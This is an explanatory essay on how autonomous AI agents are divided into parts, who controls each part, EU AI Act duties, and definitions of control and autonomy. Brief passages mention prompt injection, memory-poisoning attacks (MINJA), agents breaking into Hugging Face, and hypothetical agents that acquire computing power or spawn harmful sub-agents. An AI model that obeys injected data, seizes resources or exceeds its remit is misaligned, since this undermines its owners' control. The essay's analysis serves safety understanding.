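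Some controls create new dangers as well as costs. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a measure against one risk can itself be a source of risk. For example, Boeing added MCAS to meet a safety rule about the control column, and MCAS itself became a source of danger.

### Who can reach which part

Nobody in the invoice example can change all four parts. Gipiškis and colleagues use "upstream provider" for an organisation that develops a general-purpose model and "downstream provider" for one that sells a product containing it. The company that uses the agent may be neither kind of provider.

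**The model developer** controls the training data, the rewards and the weights, and it can change them for all its customers at once. It doesn't maintain the company's supplier list and can't set the limits on the company's bank account. If the developer publishes the weights, it gives up most of its control over copies people have already downloaded.

**The company deploying the agent** chooses the instruction, tools, permissions and data sources. It can edit the harness if it built it, but it can't correct the weights of a rented model. If the model misreads photographed invoices, the company loses money. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer may have more urgent problems to fix.

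**The user**, such as an employee who asks the agent to pay a bill, usually controls only the wording of the request and the files attached to it. The company's settings limit what the agent can do in response.

**The owner of the affected service** controls one end of the interface. A bank can refuse payments from any agent, including one whose owner is careless or criminal, without knowing its goal or code. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not retrain or instruct the OpenAI agents that broke in, so it could change only its own defences. A check by the bank and a check by the company running the agent are also less likely to fail together than two checks by that company, because different people design and run them, although both organisations might buy the same fraud-detection model.

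**The regulator** sets duties, demands information, imposes fines and can order a product off the market, but it normally changes none of the parts itself. Regulation is slower than a spending limit, but it can influence a developer that the company is too small to persuade.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it calls high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. Three of these duties correspond fairly well to the parts.

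- **Data governance** (Article 10) concerns the input data, mainly the data for training and testing. It must be relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Human oversight** (Article 14) acts mainly at the interface. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's output, disregard it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.
- **Robustness and security** (Article 15) concern the code above all, but also attacks through the data, such as poisoning.

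The Act covers the goal mainly through the system's intended purpose, not through any of these three duties. The provider declares this purpose, and it largely determines whether the system is high-risk. A badly designed reward would fall under the general duty to manage risks (Article 9).

Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent. They would apply if the company used the same model to rank job applicants. Having a manager sign every decision might not exempt the company, because the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much influence the system actually has, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

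The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's article of 3 December 2026, still gives both dates. The delay is partly due to late technical standards, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

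Systems already in use before those dates have to meet the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the language models in their agents, so coverage of existing agents will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change. The Omnibus took machinery out of the full high-risk regime and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028, to the Machinery Regulation.

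One recent ban covers all four parts. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The official examples of precautions include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting its use. William Fry thinks a provider that relied only on contract terms would struggle to show that its precautions were adequate.

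Supervision is also divided. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office generally supervises systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the company built a high-risk agent on a rented model, one authority would supervise the model and another would supervise the agent.

### What it means to be in control

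The stop button in Article 14 fits a common idea of control, that people control a machine if they can stop it. Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it. A lottery winner was not in control either, because nobody can reliably win the lottery without cheating.

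This definition applies to people and organisations as well as to machines. A thermostat is not in control of a room, because it doesn't set its own goals. The person who sets it is in control, and the thermostat is part of the means. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough different responses to cope with disturbances, as in Ashby's law
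- lower-level goals that fit the higher-level ones and each other

The goal and the loop in this list closely match the four parts, but here they describe the company, and the agent is one of its tools.

The two ideas of control lead to different conclusions when people can stop a system but are still left helpless. Suppose the company dismissed its accounts staff after the agent took over. The agent then starts paying the wrong accounts, and an employee blocks it within ten seconds. On the stop-button view, the company was in control throughout. But nobody left knows which invoices are due or how to pay them, and the suppliers soon stop delivering. On Chin and colleagues' view, the company has lost control of paying its bills, even though the agent never took control of anything. They give a similar, larger-scale example in which AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

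The Lion Air crash also fits their definition better. The pilots had a way to stop MCAS, but not the information they needed to know that they should use it. A defender of the stop-button view could fairly reply that nobody can really stop a machine without knowing that it needs stopping. But that reply brings sensing and deciding into the definition, which is most of what Chin and colleagues want.

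Their definition has weaknesses too, because what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A company that pays only 80% of its bills on time could call itself in control by declaring 80% to be its goal. A stop is much easier to test, because anyone can press the button and time the result.

Stopping also matters to people whose goals the machine doesn't serve. A criminal who uses an agent to send out forged invoices is in control by this definition, because he sets a goal and achieves it. His victims and their bank need a way to stop him. Chin and colleagues accept that one party can be in control while another has lost it, but someone standing in front of a moving robot arm cares only about being able to stop it.

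The ability to stop a system is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Even Chin and colleagues' definition requires it, since an owner who can't interrupt a system may be unable to give it a new goal. The company can test for both kinds of control by switching the agent off for one day every few months and having employees pay the bills from a list the agent doesn't maintain. This would also give the agent's supervisors some practice. Dstl's *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), the British defence guide that contains *Core Elements of AI*, warns that performance can decline when a machine does most of the work and leaves people only the tedious parts.

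## How other definitions divide an autonomous system

Chin and colleagues' four requirements describe the company that wants to stay in control. Most other definitions describe the machine, as the four-part list does, but they divide it differently because they serve different uses, such as helping lawmakers decide which products a rule covers or helping engineers work out what to build.

### Definitions for lawmakers

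A widespread definition of an AI system comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Fourie quotes it in *Agentic AI is changing the rules faster than policymakers can write them*. It covers any machine-based system that pursues explicit or implicit objectives by inferring from its input what outputs to produce. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The objectives correspond to the goal, the input to the input data and the inference to the code. The OECD has outputs, such as predictions and recommendations, where the four-part list has an interface. An output can influence the world through a person who reads it, so software that only recommends which invoices to pay counts as an AI system even if it has no access to a bank account.

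The EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording. It adds that the system operates with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. According to the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition, implicit objectives can arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The game agent that learned to run to the right had an objective in this sense, although nobody had set it. The term "predefined goal" in the four-part definition fits the reward for the coin but not what the agent learned.

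The AI Act distinguishes AI from simpler software by its ability to infer, so it excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Knight Capital's order software, which lost more than $460 million by following such rules, would probably fall outside the definition. The exclusion is deliberate, because the Act was never meant to cover everything that can do damage on its own.

### Definitions for engineers

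In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig advise designers to begin by specifying a performance measure, an environment, actuators and sensors. For a driverless taxi, the measure might combine safety, legality and speed, and the environment would include roads, pedestrians and passengers. This scheme adds the environment to the four-part list and leaves out the code, because it describes a task that the designer then writes a program to perform. The program doesn't have to contain the performance measure. An owner might judge a heating controller by comfort and fuel costs, even though the only goal stored in it is a target temperature of 20 degrees.

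In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2016) divides a physical autonomous system into three capabilities: sense, decide and act. "Sense" includes both the sensors and the software that interprets their readings, whereas the four-part list puts the sensors in the interface and the software in the code. Boulanin cites an experiment in which a change too small for people to see made a program label a picture of a lion as a library. This error falls under "sense" in his division but under code in the four-part list.

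Boulanin does not list the goal as a separate part, and only some of the systems he describes contain a goal. A landmine follows a fixed rule, such as "detonate if the weight is between X and Y kilograms". A long-range air-to-air missile has a target and a function for scoring possible routes, which its software uses to find the quickest and most fuel-efficient one. An engineer can inspect the missile's goal separately. The landmine's designer also had a purpose, but it shows only in the choice of X and Y.

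In *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*, Beggs and Tucker divide a system into a physical system, a data interface and an algorithm, and write the goal as a separate specification. The specification consists of three sets of states: a start zone, an end zone and an avoidance zone. From anywhere in the start zone, the system must eventually reach the end zone without entering the avoidance zone. Because measurements and calculations contain errors, the path the software calculates must stay further from the avoidance zone than the largest possible error.

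For a delivery robot, the end zone could be the customer's door and the avoidance zone a flight of stairs. For the heating controller, the avoidance zone matters more than the end zone, since reaching 20 degrees once is not enough. This kind of specification applies to the behaviour of the whole system, so two companies could meet it with completely different software. The zones need exact borders, which are easy to draw for stairs but very hard for "valid" invoices.

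### Sifakis's five functions

Sifakis's 2018 model divides the code much more finely. Suppose a driverless car approaches a ball that has rolled into the road.

1. **Perception** turns the sensor data into information about objects. It identifies a ball, and a child on the pavement, with their positions and speeds.
2. **Reflection** uses this information to update a model of the surroundings, including how they may change. The child may run after the ball.
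3. **Goal management** chooses the goals that matter in this situation. Avoiding a collision now has priority over arriving on time.
4. **Planning** works out actions that serve the chosen goals, in this case braking while staying in the lane.
5. **Self-adaptation** supervises the other functions and adjusts them. If the car slows less than expected, it can revise the estimate of how slippery the road is. It can also add or remove goals after an exceptional event.

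A knowledge repository supplies all five functions with maps, types of objects, goals and ready-made pieces of plans. The designers provide some of this knowledge, and the system produces the rest while it runs.

The four-part list would put nearly all of this under "code". The finer division is useful after an accident. If the car hits the child, it may have misclassified the child as a post, predicted that the child would stand still, weighted punctuality too heavily or braked too late. Each error needs a different repair. However, an investigator can tell these errors apart only if the developers built the functions separately. A single learned model that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no identifiable component for reflection or planning.

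Sifakis and his co-authors have not been consistent about how many of the five functions a machine needs to count as autonomous. In the 2018 paper, an autonomous agent uses at least one. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) require a system to perform all five with little or no help from people or other systems. A chess robot that plans its own moves but never adjusts its goals or methods is therefore autonomous only under the 2018 definition.

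### Sifakis's 2026 version

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) organises the functions around a long-term memory, which he calls the knowledge base. It has a larger role than the repository in the 2018 model. The knowledge base holds the agent's current picture of the world and itself, its goals and abilities, the rules it must obey, and the values it uses to weigh options.

Three modules read and update the knowledge base. The perception module works much as it did in the earlier model. A reactive module responds to changes in the world and covers roughly what reflection, goal management and planning did before. A proactive module monitors the agent's own condition, which was previously only a small part of self-adaptation.

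In one of Sifakis's examples, the battery of a self-driving car falls below 15%. The proactive module lists goals that would solve this, such as charging at station A, charging at station B or returning to base. It discards those that are impossible or forbidden, picks the best of the rest by criteria such as delay and energy use, and passes it to the reactive module, which plans the drive. The problem can also be social. If a factory robot has delivered several packages to the wrong places, other machines and the human supervisors may stop trusting it. The robot could then request a sensor check or offer to make test deliveries.

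An explicit memory would also let people check the reasons for an action. A car that runs a red light may lack the rule, or it may have the rule and accept the risk of breaking it, and the two cases look the same from the street. Sifakis expresses the second case as

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Agent x performs action a and knows that the norms N don't permit it. A witness can confirm the first half of the formula, but confirming the second half requires access to the agent's knowledge.

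The difference would matter if the invoice agent paid a new supplier without asking. The harness might have dropped the rule when it summarised the record, or the model might have paid even though the rule was still there. An investigator can look up the rule in the record, but not what the model learned in training. The formula therefore suits current agents less well than agents built on Sifakis's architecture, which he describes as a theoretical model.

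Sifakis also argues that today's AI agents can plan only for static surroundings. That seems too strong for the invoice agent, which chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one. But the agent doesn't plan in Sifakis's sense, which would mean working out in advance how to respond to everything the bank or a supplier might do.

### Who sets the goal

The definitions differ most on where the goal comes from. acatech requires a predetermined goal. So does Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from the US standards institute NIST. In the wording that bidt quotes, an unmanned system achieves goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. ISO/IEC instead reserves the word "autonomous" for a system that can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight.

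The reasons for requiring an assigned goal are mainly practical. If somebody set the goal, others can compare the results with it and hold that person responsible. The definition also fits the machines that people want to buy. A company wants its invoice agent to pay the bills, and if the agent started trading shares instead, the company would call it broken, not more autonomous. The definition is broad enough to include driverless taxis and most language-model agents. However, ALFUS allows one machine to assign goals to another, and after several such steps it may be hard to trace responsibility back to the person who set the first goal.

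ISO/IEC's view is closer to the original meaning of "autonomous", which is "self-governing". A machine that pursues somebody else's aim governs itself only in a limited sense. A separate word for systems that can change their own task or conditions also makes sense for safety reasons. Tests show how a system performs a certain task under certain conditions, so if the system can change either by itself, its owner can no longer rely on the tests to predict its behavior.

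The drawback of this definition is that very little on the market meets it. Waymo's driverless taxis can't change their own purpose from carrying passengers to delivering goods, so in ISO/IEC's terms they are automatic, however well they drive. A law on autonomous systems that used this definition would not apply to them. Boulanin describes the same problem in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where some states' definitions covered existing weapons and others' covered only weapons that nobody had built yet. Ships and bases in at least 30 countries have defence systems that detect incoming missiles and fire at them under computer control. Weapons of this type date from the 1980s, but a ban on autonomous weapons that used a narrow definition would not cover them.

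Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean different things. Nearly every capable system sets some goals for itself, such as controlling the centre of a chessboard or recharging a battery. Sifakis allows his agents to generate such goals but maintains that developers or users determine a machine's purpose. Fourie calls the objectives of agentic AI "self-generated", but many of his examples are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with its main task. More computing power, for instance, helps with almost any task.

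Suppose the invoice agent rents extra computers to work faster. It has set itself a new goal, but its assigned goal may be unchanged. One way to check is to see what it does when no invoices are left. If it gives the computers back, they were only a means to the assigned goal. If it keeps renting more, it is pursuing something else, which would matter to both sides of the dispute.

Assigned goals are better for finding faults, because calling an action a mistake requires a standard to compare it with. ISO/IEC's criterion is still useful as a warning sign, because a change in a system's goal or domain of use is a good reason to test it again, whatever people call the system.

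### Four systems under eight definitions

The table applies the definitions to a simple thermostat, a program that trades shares by hand-written rules, a chatbot that can only show text to its user, and the invoice agent. The AI Act defines AI systems, Russell and Norvig define agents, and Beggs and Tucker define systems in which software monitors or controls something physical. The other five define autonomy or autonomous systems.

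| Definition | Thermostat | Trading program | Chatbot without tools | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts | yes | yes | doubtful | yes |
| EU AI Act | no | no | yes | yes |
| Russell and Norvig | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beggs and Tucker | yes | no | no | no |
| Boulanin | yes | yes | only for writing replies | yes |
| Sifakis | no | no | no | partly |
| acatech | no | no | doubtful | yes |
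| ISO/IEC | no | no | no | no |

Some of these answers are matters of judgement, especially for the chatbot. It has input data, code and some kind of goal, but its only interface is a screen, and the user decides what to do with each reply. The AI Act counts it because text can influence people. Sifakis classes most current AI applications as assistants, which answer questions, rather than as autonomous systems. If a developer gives the chatbot a tool for making payments, it becomes a language-model agent, and several of the answers change even though the model is the same.

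Whether a definition covers the trading program can depend on how developers produced the code. Suppose they replace the hand-written rules with a learned model that makes exactly the same trades. The AI Act would now cover the program, and the program would also meet acatech's condition of working without detailed programming, so two of the answers would change from "no" to "yes". The change would matter a great deal to the engineers who have to test the program, but someone who lost money on one of the trades would see no difference. bidt makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, saying that it probably matters little to a victim's relatives whether a programmer wrote the machine's behaviour explicitly.

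Russell and Norvig's definition includes all four systems, because it counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent. That suits a textbook meant to cover everything from thermostats to people with one theory. ISO/IEC's definition excludes all four, unless the invoice agent can change its own goal. Neither definition helps a company decide which of its current systems to supervise more closely.

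### Parts and degrees

The thermostat and the invoice agent both have all four parts, but the agent can do far more without help. Engineers can use a list of parts to decide where to look for faults and where to place controls, but they have to measure a system's degree of autonomy separately.

The best-known scale is for cars and comes from the engineering association SAE. In Sifakis's summary, a Level 0 car has no automation, and a Level 1 car helps the driver with a feature such as cruise control. At Level 2, the car manages both speed and steering under certain conditions. At Level 3, it also monitors the road, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself only in limited areas or special circumstances, and a Level 5 car never needs a person. Sifakis gives a robotic taxi as an example of Level 5, but Waymo's taxis drive only in areas the company has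 mapped, so they fit Level 4 even though they have no driver.

Sifakis treats autonomy as having five dimensions, one for each function, and records how much a person still does in each, because a single number can't show which tasks the machine has taken over. Suppose one warehouse robot recognises objects by itself but needs a person to plan its route, while another plans its own route but needs a person to recognise objects. Neither is more autonomous overall. One system clearly ranks higher than another only if it needs less help with at least one function and no more help with any of the others.

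Boulanin, like Scharre and Horowitz, prefers to judge autonomy task by task. He sorts the functions of weapon systems into mobility, health management (such as detecting faults and managing power), cooperation with people or other machines, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. One drone might take off, navigate and land by itself but leave every attack to a person, while another might fly by remote control but choose its own targets. A single rating for overall autonomy could place the first drone above the second, although the second raises far more serious legal and moral questions.

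The US Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, went further in 2012 and concluded that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money. Its main argument, which Boulanin quotes, was that people supervise every such system to some degree, so the proper subject is the machine and its supervisors together. It added that no sailor or marine is fully autonomous either. But levels can be useful for answering a specific question about one kind of task, such as whether a driver may take her eyes off the road, which she may do at Level 3 but not at Level 2. The same scale would be little help in comparing a car with a trading program.

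Researchers who study language-model agents have also moved towards several separate measures. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey tests for five dimensions of "agenticness": interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). A system can therefore be autonomous enough to work for hours without help and still be bad at learning from its mistakes.

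Leading companies emphasise different properties when they define agents. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would fit a program without a language model. Anthropic's definition requires language models that direct their own processes and use of tools, so it would exclude such a program however independently it worked.

Even on a narrow measure, two agents can get the same score when one makes much worse mistakes. Lassiter and Bent include the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point each time it makes the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 point for misusing a tool and half a point for ignoring a better one, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. Suppose two invoice agents each have 20 opportunities. The first makes the best choice 16 times and overlooks a better tool 4 times, so it scores (16 − 2) / 20 = 0.7.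 The second makes the best choice 17 times and misuses a tool 3 times, so it scores (17 − 3) / 20, also 0.7. If the first agent lost only some time through its mistakes and the second sent payments to the wrong account, the company would much prefer the first.

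## What the four parts leave out and where they overlap

The four-part list leaves out learning and consistency over time, two of Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions. It also omits the environment, which Russell and Norvig's scheme includes, and a memory, which is central to Sifakis's 2026 architecture. These omissions matter if a system can do harm while all four parts are in order.

Almost any failure can be attributed to one of the four parts if the parts are defined loosely enough. An investigator could say "the input data didn't include it" about any event that nobody foresaw, and "the goal should have ruled it out" about any bad result. These answers don't help the investigator, because they could be given after any accident and don't show what to repair.

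### Environment

Suppose the furniture supplier asks for a deposit of 1,200 euros on a new order. The invoice is genuine and the agent pays it on the due date. The next morning the supplier goes bankrupt, which nobody outside its management had expected. The company using the agent loses the deposit, although a careful employee would have made the same payment.

More generally, as *Lifeworld Analysis* argues, only someone who knows an agent's environment can tell whether the agent's behaviour suits it. The proof about the heating controller covered only an outside temperature of 5 degrees. A list of a system's own parts can reasonably leave out the environment, but anyone who calls a system safe must say where it will run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which developers train and test agents, criticises most earlier surveys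 for concentrating on the agent.

### Memory

Some agents save notes in one run and read them in the next. Suppose that in March a software error prints "payment overdue" on every invoice from the furniture supplier. The supplier explains the error by e-mail, and the agent saves the note "Ignore overdue warnings from this supplier". In June the bank rejects a payment, and the supplier sends a genuine warning. The agent follows its note and ignores the warning, and the supplier stops delivering.

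The fault was in the note, although it was true when the agent wrote it. The June warning was accurate, the company's instruction hadn't changed, and the model and tools worked as before. The note could count as input data, because the model reads it, but also as part of the goal, because the agent follows it as an instruction. Replacing the model wouldn't help, since the new model would read the same note. The company could give each note a source and an expiry date, and rerun doubtful cases without the memory to see whether the decision changes.

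Chu's survey makes memory a separate layer in a seven-layer model of agents. One attack it covers, MINJA, planted false memories using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks it covers tested attacks that develop across several sessions, so it is hard to tell whether defences against them are improving.

### Learning after release

The loop used one function, *f*, for the code at every step. If the system keeps learning, *f* changes too:

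fₜ₊₁ = L(fₜ, rₜ)

Here L is the learning procedure and rₜ is the feedback at step *t*. A test of f₁ may reveal little about f₁₀₀.

Suppose the invoice agent gives each invoice a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and holds those above 50. The threshold rises by 1 whenever an employee releases a held invoice as valid, and falls by 10 whenever someone reports that the agent paid a forged one. In a month with 20 releases and one report, the threshold rises to 60. As it rises, the agent holds fewer valid invoices and pays more forged ones. The threshold settles when there are ten releases for every reported forgery.

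That balance may suit the company. But if the employee who checks for forgeries retires and nobody takes over, the reports stop and the threshold drifts upwards until the agent holds almost nothing. This failure comes from the missing reports, since all the feedback the agent did receive was correct and the program updated the threshold as its designers intended.

Switching off deliberate learning doesn't remove all feedback. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, give the example of a diagnosis assistant whose designers send it no results. It can still pick up information from which questions doctors ask, how often they ask and how they phrase them. They also warn that feedback can reward side effects. If an action happens to give a system more computing power and its score improves, the system may learn to acquire more of it.

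### People who rely on the system

A hospital robot might deliver medicines so dependably that a ward stops keeping its own supply. If a fire door closes one night and the robot stops in front of it, as its safety rules require, a patient could wait an hour for a drug. The same stop by the same robot would have been harmless a year earlier, when the ward still kept its own supply and a nurse would have fetched the drug from the cupboard.

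Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list reliance as a separate safety characteristic. When people depend on a system to prevent harm, it needs an effective fallback and spare capacity. The hospital could keep a small stock of urgent medicines on the ward, a precaution outside all four parts of the robot.

People who never use a system can also adapt to it. Harel and colleagues point out that pedestrians and drivers may avoid robots more than they avoid people, or may take more liberties with them. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, some will step into the road without looking, and a human driver may not stop in time.

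### Two booksellers

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

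Let P be profnath's price at the start of a round. bordeebook charges 1.270589P, and profnath then charges

0.9983 × 1.270589P ≈ 1.2684P

Each round therefore raised both prices by almost 27%, and they doubled about every three rounds. In the table, the prices given to the cent are Eisen's, and the rounded ones are calculated from the two factors.

| Moment | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
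| First sighting | $1,730,045.91 | about $2,198,000 |
| Next day | about $2,783,000 | about $2,788,000 |
| End of that day | about $2,783,000 | $3,536,675.57 |
| Peak, 18 April | about $18,652,000 | $23,698,655.93 |
| After the reset | $106.23 | $134.97 |

The figures are consistent. Multiplying $3,536,675.57 by 1.2684 eight times gives the peak price to within a fraction of a percent. If bordeebook had started at $134.97, it would have reached the peak in about 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks at one round a day. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the problem, and bordeebook then lowered its price too. The Register (2011) reported the story a week later.

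Each rule made commercial sense. profnath probably owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own one and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book from profnath, so its price had to be well above profnath's.

Neither owner could have found the problem by testing one program alone. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, bordeebook's program would have charged $127.06 and profnath's $99.83, and both prices would have stayed there. Prices spiral upwards only when the product of the two factors is above 1, and neither program had a setting for that product. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than 0.17% was enough to cause this.

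A control in one part can stop a failure that began elsewhere. Eisen says that the programs had no built-in sanity check, and a limit of $500 in either program's goal would have held both prices down. That does not show that the failure began in the goals, because each program would have worked well against most competitors even without a limit.

To bordeebook, profnath was part of the market. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the word "environment" can hide many other agents, each with its own view of its surroundings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also exchanged messages, so examining each one separately would have missed part of the cause. No one can predict every system that another will meet, but a developer can test a pricing program against copies of itself and other common pricing rules.

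### Computing power and energy

Suppose the invoice agent needs two minutes per invoice. On a normal day it finishes 100 invoices in 3 hours and 20 minutes. On the last day of the quarter, 400 invoices arrive at 9 a.m., all due by 5 p.m. The agent handles 240 of them correctly and the other 160 are late. On hardware twice as fast, the same code with the same data, goal and tools would have finished all 400 on time.

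The four-part list describes the program but not the machine that runs it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* separates the agent function, which assigns an action to every history of observations, from the program that computes it on a real machine. The agent does nothing while the program is still calculating, and this inaction has consequences. Harel and colleagues do include the machine. Their "internal environment" covers the processor, memory, batteries and operating system.

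Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that energy is the most widespread external resource, which is why many critical systems have their own batteries or generators. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a planning program enters an endless loop and uses more and more computing power. The company can set a spending limit for an agent that runs on rented computers, but if the agent reaches that limit on the last day of the quarter, the invoices will be late again.

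### Goals inside learned weights

Overlaps between the four parts are a harder problem than omissions, which anyone can fix by adding to the list. The main benefit of the division is that engineers can inspect or replace one part without affecting the others, and overlaps weaken that benefit.

An engineer can open the heating controller and read its target, but has to guess a learned model's goal from its behaviour because the model has no entry for its goal.

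Behaviour alone can't settle the question. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall a classic result about inferring rewards from actions. A reward function that gives every outcome a score of zero is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is better than another. More informative goals face a similar difficulty. A system that always picks the action with the highest score M also always picks the one with the lowest score −M, so it could be very good at pursuing M or hopeless at pursuing −M. Ruling out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds, takes an extra assumption, such as that the system is reasonably competent.

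Replacing the model can also change the goal. Suppose the old model treated invoices without a tax number as valid and the new one doesn't. If 3 of each day's 100 invoices lack the number, 3 more now go unpaid each day, although the instruction is still "Pay every valid invoice by its due date". The company meant to change only the code. Conversely, a developer who retrains a model to correct its aims may also change its skills, because the same weights hold both.

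The company can at least detect the difference by keeping a few hundred old invoices with the decisions its staff agreed on, running both models on them and looking at every disagreement. This shows where a replacement would change the company's payments, although it doesn't reveal either model's goal.

### Data that acts as a goal

Prompt injection turns data into a goal against the owner's wishes, but owners also turn data into goals deliberately. An employee might forward the supplier's letter about the broken chairs to the agent with the words "Please do what she asks". This authorises the supplier's proposal to take 400 euros off and makes it part of the agent's task. Without the employee's message, the same letter would be only evidence to consider.

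A shared document can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose the agent consults the company's payment policy whenever it is unsure what "valid" means. A colleague edits the policy, and the agent starts rejecting invoices it would have paid the day before. Anyone who inspects only the instruction will miss the change. Replacing the instruction may not be enough, because the old policy can remain in the agent's memory.

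The loop in symbols has separate places for the history and the goal, but a language model doesn't. Separating them makes inspection easier, but data can still have the effect of a goal. Even in the heating controller, a low reading worked like a higher target.

### Agents that write code and tools

Suppose the invoice agent has trouble with German number formats. It writes a short script that turns "1.200" into 1200, saves it and uses it in every later run. Writing the script was an action through the interface. The script is now part of the code, and because the model calls it by name, it is also a tool. If the script also turns an English "1.200" into 1200, the agent will pay a thousand times the correct amount on some invoices, and a new model that finds the saved script may repeat the mistake.

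A correct list of parts can therefore be wrong a day later. The company could delete everything the agent has written at the end of each run, but then the agent would have to solve the same problem again every day. It could also keep the scripts and have a programmer review each one like any other change to the code. That is easy if the agent writes two scripts a month, but reviewing fifty a day would be a full-time job.

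Agents that can change their own channels are harder still to assess. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain that such a system's behaviour and its inputs and outputs keep changing in response to each other, which can make the system unpredictable. They also warn of a conflict between a system that changes itself to serve its goal better and an operator who wants to prevent such changes.

An agent can also create other agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, describes an agent whose goal is to save the world and which starts a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look profitable but do terrible damage. Similarly, the invoice agent might start a helper with the goal "Reduce the number of unpaid invoices", which the helper could achieve by rejecting them. The company never set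 that goal, so its instruction to the invoice agent wouldn't explain the rejections.

### An agent inside its environment

Demski and Garrabrant raise a deeper objection than these overlaps, which might only be untidy engineering that better engineers could fix. They compare two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can think about the whole game without thinking about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. Other things in it can alter her, and she can alter herself.

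The loop in symbols keeps the agent and its environment apart, as with Alexei, but real systems are more like Emmy, who is part of her environment. For example, the invoice agent runs on a computer that somebody can unplug, and its developer can replace its model overnight.

Even the idea of choosing the best action becomes difficult when an agent can reason about its own program. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and whose only goal is to make money. Suppose it has studied its program and is certain that it will take the five. The probability that it takes the ten is then 0. To calculate what it would gain by taking the ten, it would have to divide by that probability, which gives 0/0, an undefined result.

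An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. In logic, a false statement implies anything, so if the agent is going to take the five dollars, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" counts as true. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that, given enough time, proves this sentence and therefore takes the five.

Copies of the invoice agent raise a related problem, even though the agent doesn't search for proofs about itself. Suppose the company runs two copies on one mailbox and both find the same unpaid invoice. If each copy treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, both will pay the invoice. Whether the copies are two agents or one agent running twice depends on where the observer draws the boundary of an agent.

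*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a mathematical version of this difficulty. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses its actions using evidence about which one it is in. No computer can run AIXI, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the environments the first one considers. Theorems that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply in such a world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI treats its own policy as fixed, as if nothing in the environment could overwrite it.

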